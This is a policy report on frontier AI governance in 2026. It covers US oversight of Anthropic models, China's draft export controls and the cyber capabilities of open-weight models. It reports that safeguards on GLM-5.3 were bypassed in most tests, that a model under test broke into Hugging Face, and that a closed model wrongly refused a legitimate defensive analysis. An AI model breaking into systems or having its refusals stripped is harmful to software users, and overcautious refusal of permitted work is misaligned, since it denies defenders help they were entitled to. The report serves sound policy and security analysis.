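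Several of these critics want some control before release. Transformer accepts that the government should oversee truly dangerous models, but calls the June system "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and acts only after customers already depend on a model. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the NSA's tests as the foundation of a workable mandatory system because they could show when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The June 2 order creates these tests but disclaims any power to act on the results.

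Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on release could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. An 18-day interruption alone probably had little of this effect. An unpredictable review before every major release might do more harm, because customers cannot plan around it.

Much of the disagreement in June was about how serious the bypass was, and there was no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses on four points: how much ability the method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the June case would score low on the first two. With a shared scale, each side would at least have to say where it disagrees, but the government would need its own experts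 to check the scores.

Those experts are scarce. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the new tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role in the tests, and it issued the June 12 order before the testing process could have existed. The government could get a model withdrawn worldwide in ninety minutes, but it seems to have relied on another company to tell it there was a problem.

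### The secret framework

On August 3, a White House official said the voluntary framework was finished but would not say what it contained. The official conceded that it was unclassified, but said this did not mean that "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

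Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that some AI companies have seen the unpublished framework, but that open-source developers who might also need to follow it were largely left out of the preview. A large developer that knows the criteria can prepare for them before it finishes a model, while a small one cannot tell whether the rules apply to it. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the framework.

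Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four agencies on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified tests or the thresholds, which developers might exploit if they knew them. Publishing how long a review lasts or how a company can contest the result would give a foreign spy little useful information.

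Two weeks later the government produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. The second question matters to allies such as Britain, whose own institute tests American models.

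The government has been only slightly more open about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse it launched in July to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House has not named the companies involved. Delaying a model's release could give such a programme more time to get flaws fixed, but the programme depends on legal protection for firms that share information about them. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods.

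### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that could replace this arrangement, but none has passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a dispute like the one over Fable 5 would happen before the public had started using the model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about a weak safeguard directly instead of waiting for a tip from a competitor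 or partner.

The Center for American Progress wants any new law to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to reverse the decision. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. These safeguards would slow the government down, so a law would probably need an emergency power that expires after a few weeks unless officials can justify it to a judge.

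Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall about 15-fold in that time. By the time a regulator began work, many more developers would probably have much cheaper models with the abilities that alarmed officials in June 2026.

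## China's controls on exporting AI models

In October 2026, four months after the US order against Anthropic, the Chinese government proposed export controls on the country's most capable AI models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had been publishing the weights of such models for anyone to download, and the proposal would largely let them continue. The government already had several ways to stop Chinese companies from transferring technology to foreigners, but it had not designed any of them for files posted on public websites.

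### The tools China already had

China's first AI rules governed what online services tell people inside the country. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could sway opinion have also had to pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company tests its model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. Many of the risks the standard lists are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system.

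The 2023 rules don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they give the regulator little control over weights released to users abroad. The rules may still influence the models those users get. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights.

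Technology exports fall under a separate catalogue, which the Commerce Ministry has revised several times since 2001. Companies may not export technologies on its prohibited list, and they need a licence to export those on its restricted list. In August 2020, while President Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministry added algorithms that recommend content to individual users to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the part of the app that buyers wanted most.

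The government can also stop foreigners from buying a company. Under rules from January 2021, an office in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, reviews foreign investments that could affect national security. It can forbid a deal or order the parties to undo one.

### How the Manus order combined them

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks. A Chinese team launched it in spring 2025 and moved the company's headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the NDRC's review office forbade the purchase and ordered the parties to withdraw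 from it. Rong also reports that Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai described such a move as going abroad by taking a bath, because the company washes off its Chinese origin before selling itself. In this case, the move did not exempt the company from Chinese controls. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an unofficial online digest, reports that the NDRC relied on its power over foreign investment, the technology catalogue and the rules on sending data abroad. It also reports that the NDRC found that the core technology came from China and that the Singapore company had not fully separated from its Chinese affiliates.

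If the digest is right, investment review, the catalogue and the data rules together blocked several ways of moving a company's technology and data out of China. Investment review can cancel a sale of shares. If a foreign buyer tries to license the software instead, the catalogue applies, and the data rules cover users' records. A company that moves its head office abroad would still have to satisfy all three for anything it had developed or collected in China.

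However, the order came late, about four months after Meta's announcement, and Manus needed another four months to leave. The parties can return shares and money, but Meta's engineers cannot unlearn anything they found out about Manus in the meantime. Rules on outbound investment that took effect on July 1, 2026 should help officials intervene earlier because, according to Rong, they govern how AI companies move their people and shares abroad.

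### The registration duty already in force

On October 16, 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. It contains a draft revision of the catalogue and a duty to register exports. The duty took effect the same day, but the draft had no legal force when it was issued.

The draft would add 40 technologies, 14 to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The public had until November 15 to comment.

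Until a revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register with the Commerce Ministry. This applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also applies to exports already under way. The company must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price.

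The announcement does not tell companies to wait for approval after registering, but registration gives officials a new record of who is sending which technology to whom. The ministry explains in published answers, CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The record therefore depends on companies' honesty and judgement.

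### Which models the draft would restrict

According to Rong, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the top ten.

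The draft would also restrict the export of models trained on what China classes as "important data", whatever their size. It would ban the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026)).

The size test can catch a model that falls far short of the compute test. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token, which is a word or part of a word:

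$$F\approx 6\,N_{\text{active}}\,D$$

Here F is the training compute in FLOP, N<sub>active</sub> is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. For example, a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, about an eighth of the limit. Developers who are short of chips have good reason to build models this way, so in China the size and ranking tests may matter more than the compute test.

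Under the ranking test, a model leaves the top ten when enough others overtake it, even though its own capabilities have not changed. Developers would also need to know which ranking counts, since a model can come third on one leaderboard and fifteenth on another.

The draft has separate tests for agents. One covers technology that can split a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, dividing up the work with at least 80% accuracy and completing individual steps with at least 90% success. An agent with a 90% success rate could pass this test and still complete all 20 steps only about 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>), if every step has to succeed and failures are independent. Others cover systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or that choose accurately among at least 200 outside tools. Rong expects the agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI's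 GLM models, to come close to these limits.

The draft also covers some chip designs and the technology for linking 10,000 or more AI chips. A Chinese company could still sell finished chips abroad but would need a licence to sell a foreign customer a complete computing centre of that size.

### Offensive cyber tools

The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and keep altering it. It would restrict, but not prohibit, exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The ministry warned that the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could threaten humanity's common security if "non-state actors" obtained it (CCTV News).

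Treating the two differently makes sense, because defenders need to find flaws in their own software but have much less use for malware that changes itself. The distinction is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Claude Mythos Preview became good at building exploits without specific training, and a Chinese model could do the same. The ministry did not explain in its answers whether a general model that can write malware on request counts as malware-generating technology. If it does, Chinese companies could not export their most capable models in any form that the catalogue covers. Otherwise, the ban applies only to purpose-built tools, which someone with a capable general model may not need.

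### Open weights get an automatic licence

The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how the ministry, in its answers, treats the ways a foreign user can get a restricted model.

| Route to the user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Not covered |
| Small version that runs on the user's own device | Not covered |
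| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Model running on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Copy installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |

Chinese export controls that leave out API access would let a foreign hacker keep using a restricted model over the internet, with only the developer's own monitoring to stop them. The United States did almost the reverse in June, when it cut off access to a model that never left Anthropic's control.

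The controls are, oddly, looser for open weights. A Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one bank in Dubai. But it could publish the same weights for everyone, including the bank, under a licence that the ministry says it would issue almost as soon as the company reported the release. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that companies could release future models with more than 2 trillion parameters this way.

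An automatic licence still gives the government some control, because officials would learn of a release before it happened and could later stop granting licences automatically for the strongest models. Catherine Thorbecke makes this point in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), which argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow of models, though it isn't doing so.

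On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration. MiniMax's registration covers both open release and overseas licensing of some recent and some forthcoming models, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). An English report said the companies had obtained "rights" to release and license models in these ways. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), a Chinese summary of the post, says they registered and then went ahead with release and licensing, which fits the announcement better.

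People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so registration did not open foreign markets to the company either. The registrations do suggest that a well-known company could complete the procedure in six days. That matters to smaller firms too. The founder of one start-up told Cailian Press that companies had previously had to guess where the limits were and had held back from foreign business.

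Other developers kept publishing their models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was available to download within a week of the announcement. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4, while the ministries were still collecting comments. The draft was not yet law, so it could not have blocked this. Moonshot probably did have to register, because K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, exceeds the size limit and an open licence permits use abroad. Yuyuan Tantian's post predates K3.1 Pro, so it doesn't show whether Moonshot registered.

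Comments closed on November 15. The next formal step is a final catalogue, but the announcement sets no deadline for it. The ministry took about a year to go from draft to final text for the revision it completed in December 2023, and about six months for the one it completed in July 2025. At that pace, the new controls would take effect between spring and autumn 2027. By then, developers could probably match a model at the draft's compute limit with much less compute.

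### Why Beijing hesitates

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop these releases, "whether through legal or other means", and infers that officials did not see models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Officials also had several reasons to want the releases.

One reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights is that they are short of computing power. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% as much compute as the United States. His figure may be too low, since he was seeking investment and Epoch AI's 2025 estimate implied about 20%. Either way, a company with few chips struggles to serve millions of foreign users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, foreigners can run the model on their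 own chips. Outside developers also improve the model for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it.

This motive could weaken. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, the analyst Alvin Wang Graylin called the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis" in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

Open weights also help Chinese companies win users abroad. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Singapore's national AI programme based one of its own models on Qwen. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards as well. A director at Zhipu said that Americans "just don't accept your API", so some Chinese companies would have little chance in the US market if they kept their weights private.

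Officials may also see open weights as good for security. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. But developers could provide this benefit without publishing the weights, by giving them to Chinese users privately. An engineer at Zhipu also argued to Cheung and Wang that few people have enough compute to threaten China with a published model, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This argument is more convincing for attacks that need thousands of copies of a model than for attacks that a criminal group could carry out with a small cluster.

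Beijing also has time to wait because Chinese models trail American ones. Webster puts the gap at roughly six months and reports that several Chinese experts expect any extraordinary danger to appear in the United States first. Officials could then block the release of comparable Chinese models, but only if they recognised the danger and acted in time, since they could not recall a model after its release.

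### Disagreement among companies and officials

Limits on open release would hurt some Chinese companies much more than others. ByteDance would lose little because it keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, but then published the weights of Qwen 3.8's top model. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press accounts of an argument inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. Start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu would lose more because they rely on openness to attract users and investors.

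The Commerce Ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft and took full account of their suggestions. A start-up would have asked for the automatic licence, but this doesn't prove that lobbying led to it.

Government bodies also have different jobs. The Commerce Ministry has to stop sensitive technology from leaving the country. The NDRC blocked the sale of Manus, but it also wrote an action plan for sharing AI with developing countries through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. The draft accommodates both aims because it would make exports to the organisation's members easier. Local governments that have subsidised AI companies and data centres would presumably prefer few limits on foreign sales, but this is a guess based on their spending, not on any city's response to the announcement.

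In July 2026 these aims of Chinese policy seemed to conflict. Reuters reported on July 7 that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

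Ten days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries must "encourage open source and openness". But on July 21 the *Financial Times* reported that regulators were still consulting AI and chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27.

Xi's speech was less one-sided than that line suggests. Webster notes that Xi next spoke about risk and keeping AI controllable, and that the phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government plan, before anyone had built a large language model. Webster thinks Chinese leaders want both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

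Chen Bing of Nankai University had already proposed a compromise in May, at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Basic open-source technology would need only a simple filing, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology vital to national security would have little or no open release. The October draft is considerably softer, because it would put frontier models under export control but automatically license their open release.

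### Dangerous capabilities or national advantage

The ministry presents the AI controls mainly as a safety measure. The prohibition on malicious-code technology supports that account, and so does the same draft's ban on exporting certain technologies involving pathogens. Both target capabilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, regardless of who leads in AI.

Much of the rest looks more like an effort to protect Chinese industry. The same list covers polysilicon plants, advanced solar panels and chip designs. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese analysts said the list needed regular updates to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Rong writes of "technology sovereignty" and describes the list as a bargaining chip in international negotiations over AI.

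The tests for large models also fit this reading better. A top-ten ranking shows which models are ahead, but it does not measure the damage a model could do, such as to a power grid. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears, unless defences have improved.

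The automatic licence for open weights makes more sense if Beijing thinks that today's models are not very dangerous and that their popularity abroad is worth more than secrecy. It would then keep selected methods, companies and chip designs at home while building a system that could restrict models later. A government mainly worried about misuse would be most cautious about open weights, because nobody can reverse their release, and one guarding its lead would not let every competitor have its best models for free.

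The legal scholar Huang Li has proposed a rule aimed much more directly at danger. Cheung and Wang report that Huang wants to forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model that could help people synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The condition on finding flaws would rule out many capable coding models, so adopting it would mean giving up much of the popularity abroad that Beijing now values. Webster suggests that a demonstration of AI-assisted pathogen design could still lead to new controls, but he notes that officials might require safer training data or stronger refusals instead of ending open release.

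## Open-weight models and distillation

On July 27, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. The US government had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 worldwide the month before, but no government could withdraw K3 once people had downloaded it. On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of a much stronger successor, K3.1 Pro.

### What Kimi can do and who can run it

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. All 2.8 trillion still have to fit in memory. Thunder Compute, which sells access to AI chips, says K3 takes about 1.56 terabytes even in a compact format and needs a cluster of servers.

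That rules out a home computer, but sixteen rented B300 chips have more than enough memory. At late-November prices they cost about $115 an hour, which is within a modest budget. Sixteen chips is also far below the limit in the US rule on remote computing.

K3 was close to the best closed models in general ability. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it ranked fourth in the world on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the same index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) adds that K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Opus 5.5.

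K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general ranking suggested. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending that network.

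K3.1 Pro closed much of this gap within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither completed the hardest one, but overall they performed about equally well. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to approved users in June, and by November anyone could download a model that roughly matched it on these tests.

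### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind at release and K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind.

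The research organisation Epoch AI measures the gap on its own general index and averages it over several months. It also has an index for hacking alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, on that index. AISI compares models on hacking exercises, which include short tasks and long simulated attacks.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
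|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 2 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5 | About 5 months, from release to public weights |

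Open-weight models seem to be further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability, which is good for defenders, but the estimates depend on the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a mixture of subjects, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026), whereas AISI put the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of tests for every period, because each test reflects what mattered when it was written.

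The lag also grows between releases. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed. The first figure matters more to someone trying to repair software in time, because it is how long only closed developers offered that level of ability.

Most of these estimates count from the release of a closed model, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This extra time helps defenders only if the laboratory tells them what is coming or lets them use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

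### What a developer can do before release

The simplest precaution is to delay releasing the weights. In August 2026 Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. This was a small version of Anthropic's staged release, but two weeks is very little time to repair software. Z.AI had also deliberately trained the model to find flaws.

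Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests too, but people who have the weights can usually train the refusals away. Often they don't need to retrain the model at all. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI had similar experiences with other open-weight models. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks.

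Moonshot tried to keep some of the ability out of the model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company saw the model's skill at exploiting flaws rise steadily during training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

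It then tested versions trained with and without this material on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the filtered version, which was the one released, solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

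*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot can meet this standard and still give attackers a capability they could not download before. K3.1 Pro meets it if better closed models already exist, but those models come with monitoring and other safeguards. AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

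Whether dangerous knowledge stays out of a model depends partly on how early the developer removes it. The best evidence that filtering can last comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. The models still knew little about the subject after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce their other abilities. However, they could use such information when it was in the prompt, so a filtered model is less safe with a search tool than without one.

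Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. A model can't reproduce a fact about a pathogen that was missing from its training data, but it can work out how to attack a program from a general understanding of how programs work. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot of extra training. K3's weights are public, so a state or a rich company could do its own extra training and leave the security exercises in. A criminal group would be much less likely to have the chips and engineers to do this.

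### What is known about misuse

The best official evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported on November 24, 2026, that there had been "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. According to CyberScoop, attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

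This shows that criminals use open models, but not how much harm the models added. Without open models, some of them would presumably have bought more resold access. Investigators also have little evidence, because an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer.

Many serious software flaws became public in October, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats these disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But disclosure of a flaw does not show that anyone exploited it, and defenders using closed models may have found many of these flaws.

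Controlled tests show more clearly what misuse could look like. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code becomes public before users get the update, and a skilled attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this by itself for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack on a simulated network in AISI's tests of K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

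The Firefox result suggests a defence that doesn't depend on controlling models. If Mozilla shipped fixes sooner after publishing them, attackers would have less time to exploit the flaws they reveal. Hospitals and factories that take months to install updates would still be exposed.

### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer collects that model's replies to many prompts and trains its own weaker model to imitate them. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

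Distillation is not inherently improper. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. The dispute is about developers that distil a closed model against its owner's terms, often using false accounts.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said they had carried out more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an account figure Forkast repeats. Anthropic based the accusation on network addresses, account details and patterns in the requests. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with all three companies, but only Anthropic can see its own traffic.

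If we assume a plausible average of 2,000 tokens per reply, 16 million replies would total 32 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 40 trillion tokens a developer might use to train a large model. Distillation on this scale can't replace the rest of training, but it could teach an already capable model to use tools or plan a long programming task. It may therefore be more valuable than the number of tokens suggests.

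The evidence about K3 is weaker. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had carried out "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Lambert's objection that Fable 5 probably came out too late to matter. Fable 5 was publicly available for three days in June and again from July 1, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. In that time, Moonshot could have collected some of Fable 5's replies for the last stage of training, but it could not have built most of K3's abilities on them. This timing does not rule out distillation from older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

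The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so poor at writing exploits. If a closed model's safeguards blocked dangerous answers, a developer copying its replies would get few examples of them. A White House memorandum from April also said that illicitly distilled models did not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this as a general rule, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to its own training material and exercises, so safeguards on American models may delay a Chinese developer without preventing it from gaining that ability.

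### Why bans and export rules reach it only partly

Anthropic's figures imply fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a number an ordinary programmer could easily reach. To detect distillation, a model developer has to notice that thousands of accounts send related questions or use similar payment methods. If it bans them, whoever runs the accounts keeps the replies already collected and can open new accounts or go through a reseller.

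Better detection seems to slow distillation, as the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 suggests. Developers can also limit how many requests a new customer may send and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures also affect honest customers, who get slower access and find it harder to check the model's work.

Export controls fit distillation poorly because what crosses the border is individual answers, such as a poem or a spreadsheet correction, which become useful for training only when someone combines millions of them. A rule against serving Chinese developers would run into the problem Anthropic had in June, when it could not tell which of its users were foreign. The government could put a company on a trade blacklist after catching it distilling a model, but the company could still get access through subsidiaries and resellers. No rule on accounts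 can protect an American open-weight model such as Ergo, because a foreign developer can download the model and generate as much training data as it likes.

### The case for open weights

Open weights lower prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Once a model's weights are public, any cloud company can run it, which limits what its developer can charge users, including attackers.

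Some safety research requires a model's weights, including work by AISI staff on what happens inside models. Outsiders can also test a model with published weights for as long as they like without asking its developer for access.

Local control became a more persuasive argument for open weights after the US government shut down Fable 5, because nobody can withdraw a model that a company runs on its own servers. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives examples with less commercial appeal, such as speech models for the Māori language and a phone-based model that diagnoses cassava leaf disease offline. These are good arguments for openness in general, but hardly for publishing a model that writes exploits, since uses like these don't require that ability.

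The argument that open weights help defenders applies directly to dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, the American site where many developers publish weights. Just Security reports that Hugging Face first asked an American closed model to analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards wrongly classified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to respond. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI also argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools without depending on a few closed companies.

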